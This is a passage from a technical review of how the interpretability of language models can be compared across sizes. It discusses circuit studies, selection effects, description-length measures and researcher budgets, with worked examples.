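When the fixed task is two-digit addition, the large model looks easier to explain because its circuit has 100 neurons and the small model's has 400. The small model might be combining several unreliable shortcuts, where the large one has a single procedure that works.

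Matching accuracy at 95% means comparing one-digit addition in the small model with four-digit addition in the large one. The large model now looks somewhat harder to interpret, with 250 neurons compared to 150 in the small model.

If the edge of ability is the hardest task a model gets right 70% of the time, we compare two-digit addition in the small model with the word problem in the large one. The large model's circuit is 7.5 times as big, with 3,000 neurons to the small model's 400. But to solve a word problem, a model has to read it, choose the operations and carry results from one step to the next. If the problem takes six steps, the large model's circuit has 500 neurons per step, not much more than the small model's 400. Dividing by the number of steps is a crude correction, since the model may not use the steps a person would.

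### Four simple tasks in the Pythia models

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, gave every model the same four tasks, choosing ones that even small models can learn. Two were verb agreement and the John-and-Mary task from the previous section. The others were choosing a pronoun that fits a name and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

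"LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale" tested Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters on the same tasks, and searched for circuits in those with up to 2.8 billion. It repeated the search at checkpoints throughout the 300 billion tokens of training. Each circuit was the smallest found that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

Every model except the smallest finished training with about the same performance on each task. The study therefore nearly matches the models on accuracy as well, and differences in performance can't explain much of what it found.

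Researchers worked out how models do the John-and-Mary task. Some attention heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output. These main steps were the same in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and they stayed the same during training while individual heads changed roles. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head started copying names after about 4 billion training tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion, but the model could still do the task because other heads copied the names.

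This is good evidence that an explanation of a small network can carry over to a larger one of the same family, though perhaps not to other families. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compares models with about a billion parameters and reports that the same task can depend on entirely different classes of attention head in different models.

Although the steps stayed the same, the circuits had more components in larger models. The correlation between a model's size and the number of components in its circuit was 0.9 for the task about years, 0.72 for both the John-and-Mary task and verb agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns. With six models and one average for each, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, so only the correlation for the task about years is significant. The averages also include early checkpoints, when the models could not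 yet do the tasks and their circuits mean little.

It is also unclear whether parameter count is the right measure of size here. In the copying experiment by Bayat Makou and colleagues, the Pythia model with 410 million parameters had a larger circuit than the one with 1 billion. The 410-million-parameter model has many more connections, so circuits may grow more with the number of components the search can choose from than with the number of parameters.

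The same prompts may amount to one task for one model and several for another. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), examples within one human-defined task can rely on different mechanisms, which the usual search combines into a single circuit. If a large model used three mechanisms for verb agreement and a small model used one, the large model's circuit could be three times as big even if each of its mechanisms was as simple as the small model's.

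### Matching models by the facts they know

Venkatesh (2026) comes closest to testing these designs directly, in *Architecture, Not Scale*. He collected 493 facts with one-token answers, such as the capital of France, and kept those each model answered correctly. He then ablated attention heads, starting with the most important, until the model's accuracy had fallen by 80%. The fewer heads this took, the more concentrated the behaviour was.

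He did this under two conditions. In one, each model was tested on all the facts it knew. In the other, every model in a family was tested on the facts they all knew, which fixes the task and matches accuracy at the same time. These are the results for Pythia, with the total number of heads calculated from each model's layers:

| Model | Heads in the network | Facts known | Heads ablated, own facts | Heads ablated, 84 shared facts |
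|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 144 | 91 | 135 | 135 |
| 1.4 billion | 384 | 265 | 36 | 50 |
| 6.9 billion | 1,024 | 357 | 4 | 93 |

When each model was tested on its own set of facts, larger models looked far more concentrated, with the number of heads needed falling from 135 to 4. On the facts shared by all the models, the middle model needed the fewest heads, so there was no steady trend with size.

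The largest model's own facts include 273 that are not in the shared set, and these are probably harder. The model may get many of them right by only a small margin, so slight damage could make it fail on them. The number of heads that must be damaged to break a behaviour therefore depends on how fragile the behaviour is as well as how concentrated it is.

The figure of 4 heads needs replication. Venkatesh reports that ablating layer 16 of the largest model removed all its accuracy on its own facts, but that ablating any single layer removed no more than 30% on the shared facts. The shared facts should be a subset of the model's own, so it is hard to see how both results can be right.

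For a second family, Qwen2.5, the results table lists one head at every size under both conditions, though the paper elsewhere reports eight for the smallest model. Venkatesh attributes this concentration to a design in which groups of attention heads share some of their parameters. He acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data and methods, so the design may not be the cause.

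A behaviour that depends on one head may still be hard to understand. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the most important head was in the first layer for both the facts and the John-and-Mary task, so it may do something that many behaviours need. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found such components to be common. They searched for circuits of attention heads and MLPs for six tasks in several models. Ablating another task's circuit reduced accuracy nearly as much as ablating the task's own. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points under one search method and 5.4 under another.

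### A task that only the largest model could do

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind, answers multiple-choice questions. Smaller versions of Chinchilla could not do this task, where guessing among the four options gives 25% accuracy.

| Chinchilla model | Accuracy when it must give the letter | Accuracy when scored on the text of the answer |
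|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model had learned some of the answers but could not match them to their letters. The researchers tested this with questions that require no knowledge, such as which option is the same as a given word. Only the largest model did better than chance.

Researchers found 45 components in Chinchilla, under 1% of its 5,200 attention heads and MLPs, that act directly on the output and account for 80% of the positive contributions to the right letter. When they replaced these components' activity with that from a question with a different answer, the model mostly gave the other question's letter. The search methods developed on small models therefore still worked at 70 billion parameters, at least for the last part of the circuit. The researchers left most of the earlier part unexplored.

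Explaining what the components do was less successful. The most interesting heads attend to the letter of the correct answer and copy it to the output. The researchers hypothesized that these heads look for "the Nth item in a list" and tested this by changing the labels. When they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, their simplified version of the heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The explanation was therefore partly right, but the heads also depended on the particular letters.

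The study has no small model to compare with, so we can't conclude from it that larger models are harder to explain. Lieberum and colleagues also note that earlier work on small models usually didn't examine what information the heads were passing on. Some of those explanations might also have turned out to be partial if anyone had tested them this way.

A task can also be at the edge of a model's ability because it is rare in the training data. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the smaller Chinchilla models failed at multiple-choice questions for this reason, not because the task is inherently difficult. Later results support this, since newer models with 2 to 4 billion parameters did better than chance on a simple multiple-choice test, one of Li and Subramani's six tasks.

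Tigges and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that models learn tasks in order of how often the training text requires them. If that is right, an ability-edge comparison tests large models on rarer behaviours than it does small models, and rarity could affect the size of the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found larger circuits for copying rare words than common ones, although the computation seemed to be the same.

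### Two selection effects

Published circuits are not a representative sample of what models do. Researchers usually choose a clearly defined behaviour because its circuit will be easier to interpret, according to *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls this "streetlight interpretability" and notes that attempts to study arbitrary circuits have been less successful.

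*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) uses published circuits as replication exercises, including those for the John-and-Mary task, comparing years, completing acronyms, matching brackets, modular addition and finding the largest number in a list. Most of these tasks have a short rule that a person could write down in advance. A preprint on larger models, *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026), reports that algorithmic tasks like these have more compact circuits than natural-language tasks.

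Publishing only successful explanations can hide an effect of model size. Suppose researchers can explain half of the behaviours they try in a small model but only a tenth in a large one. If they publish only the successes, the circuits from the two models could be equally clear and equally small. A fair comparison therefore needs a record of every behaviour the researchers tried to explain, including the failures.

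The second selection effect comes from the models. A model that can't do a task may have no behaviour to locate, as *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) points out. *MIB* (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which gives a standard set of models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, the same tasks with the same altered inputs. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the comparisons focus on model-task pairs with at least 75% accuracy.

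Such a threshold is reasonable for comparing search methods, which is the benchmark's purpose, but it can distort a comparison of model sizes. In the invented arithmetic example, a threshold of 75% leaves the small model with one task and an average circuit of 150 neurons. The large model keeps three tasks and has an average of 147, so the two look almost the same. Lowering the threshold to 70% adds one task to each and raises the averages to 275 for the small model and 860 for the large one.

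Averaging only over tasks that both models pass would avoid this, but it would leave out everything that only the large model has learned. The small model's abilities would determine the shared set, as they nearly did in Venkatesh's study, where the set consisted of 84 of the 91 facts that the smallest Pythia model could recall.

### Sampling behaviours at random

Researchers could instead pick passages at random from ordinary text and try to explain each model's next-token predictions. Because they don't choose the behaviours, the share they explain is an estimate for the model's behaviour as a whole. Kervadec and colleagues sampled Wikipedia this way, but they counted connections without trying to explain them.

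Some researchers have tried to find behaviours automatically. The method in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) groups predictions that would change a model's weights in similar directions during training, on the theory that they use similar mechanisms. It assumes that each prediction uses only one mechanism, which the paper calls "likely unrealistic". *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) describes a nearly automatic pipeline that produces thousands of circuits from raw text. In its examples, groups that seemed to have a single mechanism turned out to combine several. Evaluating the circuits remains an open problem.

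Random text also contains many predictions that aren't worth studying. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) collected 1,000 short Wikipedia passages for Gemma 2 2B, using filters to avoid very predictable tokens and common function words. GPT-5.4 rated the resulting graphs, and the researchers read the ten with the highest ratings and found two interesting. In one, the text described a highway following "the North", and the model predicted "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the sentence had not mentioned water, which suggests that the model was already predicting the name of a river.

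The two-in-a-thousand figure doesn't estimate how much of Gemma 2 2B is interpretable, because the ratings measured how interesting the graphs were and nobody reviewed the other 990 by hand. Selecting the interesting graphs also brings back the problem that random sampling was supposed to solve.

Without that selection, explaining 100 random predictions in each of two models would take 200 researcher-days at the rate Gao and colleagues reported for their sparse networks, which was one researcher-day per circuit. If researchers could explain about half of the predictions in each model, the 95% margin of error on the difference would still be about 14 percentage points. Explaining one prediction may also reveal little about others. Li and Subramani found that the neurons shared by at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for a single example.

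Random sampling doesn't remove the need to choose a design either. If both models get the same random passages, the larger one will predict many of them better, as in any fixed-task comparison. Researchers could report separately on the tokens that both models predict well and the tokens that only the larger one predicts well. The first group would allow a comparison at similar accuracy, and the second would show how much of the larger model's extra ability researchers can explain. The sample would still miss behaviours that hardly ever occur in ordinary text, including any that matter for safety.

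## Can interpretability be defined as the length of the shortest description?

Every measure so far depends on something the researcher chooses, such as a judge, a test text, a dictionary or a task. Some researchers have proposed that a network is easier to interpret if a shorter description explains it, a definition that might need fewer of these choices. They build on the minimum description length (MDL) principle from statistics, under which the best explanation is the one that needs the fewest bits in total. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so picking one item from a list of 1,024 takes 10 bits.

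### Paying for the explanation and for its errors

MDL uses a two-part code. Someone who wants to communicate data first states an explanation, then corrects whatever the explanation gets wrong:

$$L(\text{data})=L(\text{explanation})+L(\text{data}\mid\text{explanation}).$$

Without the second term, the shortest explanation would always be to say nothing.

In the invented example from the section on test text, the word "stop" appears 100 times in 100,000 tokens, and the "stop" feature is active on the 10 uses that follow "don't" or "can't". Suppose each word of a description takes 16 bits, enough to pick it from a list of 65,536 words. The reader has the text and knows how many tokens the feature is active on, but not which ones.

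| Description | Bits to state it | Bits to correct it over 100,000 tokens | Total | Total over 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 144 | 144 | 1,468 |
| "stop" | 16 | 44 | 60 | 480 |
| "stop after don't or can't" | 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 |

With "stop" as the description, the correction has to specify which 10 of the 100 uses are active, out of about $2^{44}$ possibilities. On the shorter text, the vague description gives a shorter total. On the longer one, the precise description shortens the correction by far more than the 64 bits it adds. Every misleading "stop" adds to the total length, whereas a test on ten excerpts often misses them all.

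### A sparse autoencoder as a code

In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) treat an SAE as a way of sending a network's activations to somebody else. The sender transmits the dictionary once. For each token, the sender then lists which features are active and how strongly, and the receiver rebuilds the activations. Instead of paying for corrections, the researchers fix the error they will tolerate and look for the shortest code that stays within it. The cost per token is at most about

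$$L_0\,(B+\log_2 D),$$

where $D$ is the dictionary size and $B$ is the number of bits for each strength. With 32 active features and 8 bits per strength, a dictionary of $2^{15}$ features costs $32\times(8+15)$, or 736 bits per token. A dictionary of $2^{20}$ features costs $32\times(8+20)$, or 896. The larger dictionary gives a shorter code only if it reaches the same error with 26 active features or fewer.

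The description also has to include the dictionary. If the layer has 768 neurons and each number takes 8 bits, the smaller dictionary takes about 200 million bits and the larger one 6.4 billion. Suppose the larger one needs only 20 active features. The table divides the bits for each dictionary by the number of tokens described.

| Tokens described | Bits per token, $2^{15}$ features, 32 active | Bits per token, $2^{20}$ features, 20 active |
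|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 937 | 7,002 |
| 10 million | 756 | 1,204 |
| 100 million | 738 | 624 |
| 1 billion | 736 | 566 |

The larger dictionary becomes worthwhile at about 35 million tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that the dictionary adds a negligible amount to the description length when there is a lot of data. That is reasonable for a computer, but a person will never read the explanations of a billion tokens and still has to learn what the features mean, so the top rows better reflect a human reader's situation.

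A dictionary can be too large as well as too small, even when the description length doesn't count the dictionary itself. Ayonrinde and colleagues showed this with SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits, all with the same reconstruction error. Small dictionaries needed many active features, which were fragments of digits, and the activation strengths took up most of the code. Very large dictionaries needed few active features, but these resembled whole digits from the data, and specifying which ones were active took more bits. The shortest code came from a dictionary in between, whose features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. A researcher who minimised L0 alone would have chosen the largest dictionary. The experiment used small images, and the researchers judged the features by eye.

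The paper compares several ways of encoding GPT-2's activations. A public SAE with 25,000 features and an L0 of 65 takes 1,405 bits per token, using 7 bits for the strength of each active feature. Sending all 768 activations directly takes 5,376 bits. The paper gives 13,993 bits for a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible 128-token text, apparently by multiplying two terms that its formula adds. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits, still more than the SAE. The comparison favors the SAE because it explains only 93% of the variance, while the alternatives are exact. If the leftover errors were random noise, reducing the squared error to a quarter could take up to one more bit per neuron, or 768 bits per token.

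Description length can also be a criterion for when feature splitting is worthwhile. Suppose two features are each active on 10% of tokens. An SAE can keep these two features or split them into three, one for tokens where both are active and one for tokens where each is active alone. Splitting always lowers L0, but if the two features are independent, it slightly lengthens the code, from 0.94 to 0.95 bits per token. If they occur together on 8% of tokens, splitting shortens the code to 0.69 bits.

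### Describing parameters, computations and proofs

A short description of a network's activations may leave out how the network computed them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) instead describes the weights that the network uses on each token. The researchers write every weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each the product of one column of numbers and one row. A second network estimates which pieces each token needs. Ablating the others, fully or partly and in any combination, should hardly change the output, even when the combination is chosen to do the most damage. Earlier versions of the idea, such as *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), mainly used toy models.

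Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into pieces, about 10,000 of which are in use. The model uses an average of 205 of them per token. Naming 205 pieces from a list of 10,000 takes about 2,700 bits. A reader who doesn't already have the list needs the pieces themselves, which have between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers each. At 8 bits per number, the 205 pieces for a single token take between 2.5 and 6.3 million bits.

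The formula that the researchers use to group pieces covers both readers:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\,(\log_2 k+\alpha\, r_i).$$

Here $k$ is the number of groups, $s_i$ is the number of tokens that need group $i$, and $r_i$ is the number of pieces in that group. Naming a group to someone who has the whole list takes $\log_2 k$ bits. The number of bits needed to send the group itself is proportional to $r_i$, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight $r_i$ gets. The researchers did not tune $\alpha$ carefully, so the method doesn't give a single description length for the model.

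The errors also add to the description length. When the model kept only the pieces each token needs, its loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, the loss it had after about 12% of its training. This increase of 0.23 nats means that encoding the text with the model's predictions takes an extra 0.33 bits per token.

Bushnaq and colleagues say that the length they minimise is only a proxy for what they want, which is a short description of the computation, including how pieces interact inside neurons. A description of the weights in use doesn't provide that. They also know of no general measure of how simple a piece is.

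Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, apply the two-part code to the whole computation. Their explanation splits the network into parts, says how the parts connect, and gives each part a meaning that a person can understand. Since researchers already have the network's exact weights, they can set a minimum level of faithfulness and look for the shortest explanation that meets it. The length is

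$$L=L(\text{wiring})+\sum_{f}L(\text{part }f)+L(\text{what the parts mean}).$$

The paper illustrates this with a network that recognises 8 animals and 8 colours. A single part that handles both needs a table of 64 rows with 6 bits each, or 384 bits. Separate animal and colour parts need 8 rows of 3 bits each, or 48 bits together, plus perhaps 20 for the wiring. The split saves 316 bits, so it shortens the explanation as long as explaining the new parts adds no more than that. Gauderis and colleagues call this condition the parsimony criterion. Their framework is theoretical so far.

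A description can also be a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks give larger numbers more attention and copy the number they attend to. The researchers used this knowledge to prove lower bounds on a network's accuracy, and measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it.

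| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy (average) | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every possible input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% | $2^{30}$ |
| Check the network's three main paths separately | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Also use how attention depends on the size of the number | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
| The same, without a step that uses which parts barely vary | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% | $2^{13}$ |

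Unexplained dimensions are the free values a proof must check because it assumes no structure for them. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs generally left fewer of them, so shortening a proof took more understanding. Shorter proofs also guaranteed lower accuracy. Among proofs of the same length, those for networks that fitted the simplified account of attention more closely tended to guarantee higher accuracy. Unlike an explanation score, a proof guarantees lower accuracy if the explanation is wrong. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a test for any mechanistic explanation, whatever method produced it.

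Larger networks could be a problem for this approach. When Gross and colleagues simplified three matrices separately, each with a small error, the proof had to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual combined error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. A deeper network has more places for errors to combine, so its shortest useful proof could be much longer even if its mechanism is simple. This is a prediction, because the study covers only one-layer networks.

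### How description length changes with size

A researcher can divide the same description length by different quantities. In the invented example below, the small network has 100 million parameters, a layer of 1,000 neurons, and an SAE with $2^{15}$ features, 32 of them active. The large network has 6.4 billion parameters, a layer of 4,000 neurons, and an SAE with $2^{18}$ features, 48 of them active. The loss explained is how much each network, with its SAE in place, improves on a model that only counts word pairs.

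| Measure | Small network | Large network | Which looks easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total bits for the dictionary | 262 million | 8.4 billion | Small |
| Dictionary bits per parameter | 2.6 | 1.3 | Large |
| Bits per token | 736 | 1,248 | Small |
| Loss explained | 1.0 | 1.8 | |
| Bits per token for each unit of loss explained | 736 | 693 | Large |

Total bits matter to someone who wants to understand everything in the network, and bits per token to someone who wants to understand one prediction. Bits per parameter mostly measure how redundant the network is, and redundancy that the description leaves out doesn't help the reader. Bits per unit of loss account for the larger network doing more, but equal reductions in loss aren't equally hard to explain, since counting word pairs is enough to achieve the easy ones. Comparing networks at several levels of loss would be more informative than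 using one ratio.

These differences affect how to interpret the finding that larger networks need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error. Doubling a dictionary adds one bit per active feature, or 32 bits per token if 32 features are active, but it also doubles the number of bits needed to describe the dictionary itself. The description length therefore increases slightly when measured in bits per token and greatly when measured in total bits.

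None of these studies measures the length of explanations across a range of network sizes. Ayonrinde and colleagues worked with digits and one size of GPT-2, Bushnaq and colleagues with very small language models, and Gross and colleagues with toy networks. The evidence on larger networks concerns how far one can compress the weights, rather than how long the explanations are.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, compressed Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded every weight to one of a limited number of levels and found the smallest number of levels that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. They compared the result with the local learning coefficient $\lambda$, which measures how quickly the set of nearly equivalent weight settings shrinks as the tolerated increase in loss, $\epsilon$, gets smaller. If many settings do almost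 the same job, $\lambda$ is small and nobody needs to state the weights precisely. For a network with $d$ weights,

$$\text{bits per weight}\approx\frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac{1}{\epsilon},\qquad \text{total bits}\approx\lambda\log_2\frac{1}{\epsilon}.$$

In an ordinary statistical model, where each parameter has its own effect, $\lambda$ is $d/2$. In a neural network it is smaller. If one network has ten times as many weights as another and a $\lambda$ four times as large, it needs four times as many bits in total but 60% fewer bits per weight.

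In the experiments, checkpoints with a higher estimated $\lambda$ needed more levels, and the relationship was nearly linear over much of training ($R^2$ of 0.98). The estimates rose during training, so the weights became harder to compress over that period. Each fit follows one model through training, so the results concern scale in training tokens, not parameters. The paper describes the linear quantity as levels in one place and bits in another. The formula predicts that bits are linear in $\lambda$, and levels and bits can't both be linear over a wide range.

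A tolerance of 0.5 is also generous, because it allows the probability of the correct next token to fall to about 61% of its previous value, as a geometric average. The researchers chose it because the loss began to rise steeply there, and they report similar results for other tolerances. The same tolerance can still mean a more serious loss of ability for a large network than for a small one, as with sparse replacements. Rounding a network's weights also doesn't make the network easier to read.

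### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that a short description may be unreadable. A compressed file is shorter than the original document, but nobody can read it. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore allow only codes with "independent additivity", meaning that a reader can understand each feature separately, and the explanation of several features is their separate explanations added together. A reader of 32 such features needs 32 explanations, but if every pair could interact, the reader would also have to consider 496 pairs.

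Gauderis and colleagues also accept that a concise description isn't necessarily easy to read. They suggest choosing a code that gives short lengths to structures people tend to find readable, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. If the code ranks descriptions in the same order as a reader would, shortening a description is guaranteed to make it easier to interpret. The approach therefore depends on whether the code does this, which the theory can't establish. They are somewhat encouraged by a conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a capable system, though their proofs don't depend on it.

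A description can also be short because it is a lookup table. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a decomposition with a separate piece for every input that only reproduces the network's output on that input. Each token then needs only one piece, but the pieces reveal nothing about how the network works. Including the dictionary in the description length penalises this, and so does requiring that unneeded pieces can be ablated in any combination. Their own decomposition meets that requirement only partly. A 20-step search for damaging combinations changed the output by 0.83 (in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ), and a 160-step search changed it by 25. They argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, because an adversary can add up harmless noise from many unused pieces.

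Another objection is that length depends on what the reader already knows. "Days of the week" takes four words for someone who has the concept, but anyone else needs the seven names and some account of a calendar. A standard result about computer programs limits this problem. Switching from one general-purpose language to another changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator. This limit is the same for every network, so the choice of language can't account for arbitrarily large differences between them. But the limit could be enormous if the translator has to include an explanation of chemistry.

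Gauderis and colleagues separate the description lengths of a network's wiring and parts, which depend only on the network and the chosen code, from the length of an explanation of what the parts mean, which depends on the reader. Researchers could compare networks on the first two lengths alone, but they would miss a disadvantage of larger networks if those networks have more concepts that people have no words for.

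The usual theory also assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, so "the first wrong step in a proof" counts as a short description even for a reader who can't check proofs. Gauderis and colleagues say this assumption is a poor model of people and point to a recent proposal, epiplexity, that measures complexity for an observer with limited computation.

Finally, no general procedure can find the shortest description of arbitrary data and confirm that nothing shorter exists. Researchers can only find upper bounds on its length, which any adequate description provides. Gauderis and colleagues prove that their formula gives such a bound. A small upper bound is enough to show that a network has a short explanation. But like the lower bounds from explanation scores, upper bounds don't reliably rank two networks, because one network's bound may be further from its shortest possible length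 than the other's.

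## How much does the answer depend on the effort spent?

The gap between the shortest known description of a network and the shortest possible one depends partly on how long people have searched. Explanation scores, circuits and sparse replacements also tend to improve with more work. If a larger network needs more work before its score stops rising, a small-budget study will make it look harder to interpret than a large-budget study would.

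The effort includes both researchers' time and computation, and papers report some kinds much better than others.

| Kind of effort | What papers usually report | What they usually leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Training a sparse replacement | Dictionary size and number of tokens | Trial runs and discarded settings |
| Writing descriptions | The explainer and the examples it saw | Time spent improving the prompt |
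| Testing descriptions | The scoring method and the scorer | Total cost |
| Choosing behaviours | The behaviours they explained | The number they tried |
| Researchers' time | Very little | Hours, experience, and time spent on failures |

### Hours per prompt

There are few published figures for how much time researchers spend interpreting a network. Gao and colleagues spent a researcher-day on each circuit in their sparse networks. Anthropic says it takes a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits in attribution graphs, which are diagrams that trace a model's answer through learned features, even for prompts with only tens of words.

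In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report that the same method, attribution graphs, gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku. If each prompt took three hours, successful or not, one satisfying explanation would take about 12 hours on average.

Lindsey and colleagues say this success rate is difficult to quantify precisely, and "satisfying" was their own judgement. The rate also depends on when they gave up. If they had spent a week on every prompt, they might have understood more than a quarter of them. To compare success rates for two networks, we need to know that the researchers allowed the same time for each.

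We also need to know how many prompts researchers tried, because papers tend to report only the successes. With a success rate of 25%, trying eight prompts gives a 90% chance of at least one success, since $1-0.75^8=0.90$. With a success rate of 5%, it takes 45 prompts for the same chance. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their case studies are successes and a biased sample.

A failure to find a feature can also be hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyming word before writing the line that ends with it. They found features for these planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, the model may not have planned ahead, or their dictionary of 30 million features may have lacked the right ones. The existing dictionary can't show which explanation is right, but a larger one might.

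Researchers also get faster with practice. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their interface for exploring graphs takes some time to master. A team that studied a small network before a large one would bring more skill to the large one. Alternating between the networks would reduce this bias.

### The cost of training dictionaries

The largest public collections of SAEs show how much computation this work can take. Google DeepMind (2024) used about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B to produce Gemma Scope, and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. The main release has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes, roughly five times as much, to produce its successor, Gemma Scope 2.

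Koriagin and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16,000 features with almost no loss of quality by reusing 20 million different tokens instead of storing 1.28 billion. At two bytes per number, this reduces storage from about 10 terabytes to 160 gigabytes. Two studies with the same token budget can therefore need very different amounts of storage.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs of the same sizes for five models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 features, and four layers of each model have dictionaries of up to a million. The total effort is still greater for the largest model, which has wider activations and more than three times as many layers as the smallest.

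The collection includes cross-layer transcoders, the replacement components used to build attribution graphs, only for the two smallest models. Each transcoder feature can write to its own layer and all later ones, so with a fixed number of features per layer, the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers. The difference in layer count alone means the largest model would need about 12 times as many parameters as the smallest. Anyone who wants to compare attribution graphs across all five models would first have to train transcoders for the other three.

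Estimates for the earlier Gemma 2 models show how fast training time can grow. Training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features on 1 billion tokens for the 2-billion-parameter model would take about 210 hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI. Training one with 5 million features on 3 billion tokens for the 9-billion-parameter model would take about 3,800 hours, 18 times as long. The additional features and tokens account for a factor of 7.5, and the network's greater width and depth account for the remaining factor of 2.4.

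### The cost of describing every feature

EleutherAI estimated in July 2024 that describing and scoring 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000. Much of the saving comes from changing the test. These are its estimates for a million features with Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Step | Cost per million features |
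|---|---|
| Writing the descriptions | $3,400 |
| Scoring by simulation | $96,000 |
| Scoring by detection or fuzzing | $2,540 |

The scoring costs assume five excerpts per feature, which is a very small test. With 100 excerpts, detection would cost 20 times as much, or about $51,000 per million features. This is close to the $55,000 implied by Paulo and colleagues' estimate for the same model and number of excerpts. Describing the 1.5 million features and testing them this thoroughly would cost about $81,000, nearly ten times EleutherAI's figure.

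Testing descriptions takes most of the budget even with a less expensive model. Paulo and colleagues estimate that Llama 3.1 70B can write descriptions of a million features for $200. At the price given earlier, scoring them by detection would cost about $5,900. They also found that showing the explainer more examples raised scores only slightly. Researchers with money left over would probably learn more by testing the descriptions on more text, since small tests often fail to show that a description is too broad.

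The cost per feature depends little on the size of the subject model, so the total cost grows with the number of features in the dictionary. At the prices in Paulo and colleagues' estimates, describing all 16 million features of the SAE for GPT-4 would cost about $3,200, and testing the descriptions by detection would cost about $94,000.

### When the ranking depends on the budget

Suppose a network's score after $b$ hours of work is

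$$S(b)=c\,\frac{b}{b+h},$$

where $c$ is the score it approaches with unlimited work and $h$ is the number of hours it takes to get halfway there. Let the small network have $c=0.60$ and $h=10$, and the large one $c=0.80$ and $h=60$. These numbers are invented, and the score could be any of the measures in the earlier sections for which higher is better.

| Hours spent on each network | Small network | Large network |
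|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 140 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 500 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

Setting the two formulas equal gives $0.6(b+60)=0.8(b+10)$, so the curves cross at 140 hours. Even if both measured correctly, a team with 50 hours per network would conclude that the small network is easier to interpret, while a team with 500 hours would conclude the opposite.

A team that stopped at 100 hours would give the small network a score of 0.55 and the large one 0.50. But over the last ten hours, the small network's score would have risen by only 0.005 and the large one's by 0.02. Publishing these increases alongside the scores would warn readers that the ranking might change with more work.

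It would be better still to publish the whole curve. Let $x$ be a plan for spending the budget, such as a number of researcher-hours, a dictionary size and a number of descriptions per unit. Let $s_M(x)$ be the score that the plan achieves on network $M$. The curve is the best score within each budget:

$$S_M(b)=\max_{x:\ \text{cost}(x)\le b}\ s_M(x).$$

This curve cannot fall as $b$ grows, because any plan that fits a small budget also fits a larger one. Researchers can try only a few plans, so the curve they measure will lie on or below the true one. They also have to calculate every score on text or prompts not used in the work, so that lucky attempts don't inflate the scores.

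The same curves show how much work it takes to reach a given score, which may be more useful to someone who needs a particular level of understanding.

| Score required | Hours for the small network | Hours for the large network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 20 | 60 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.55 | 110 | 132 |
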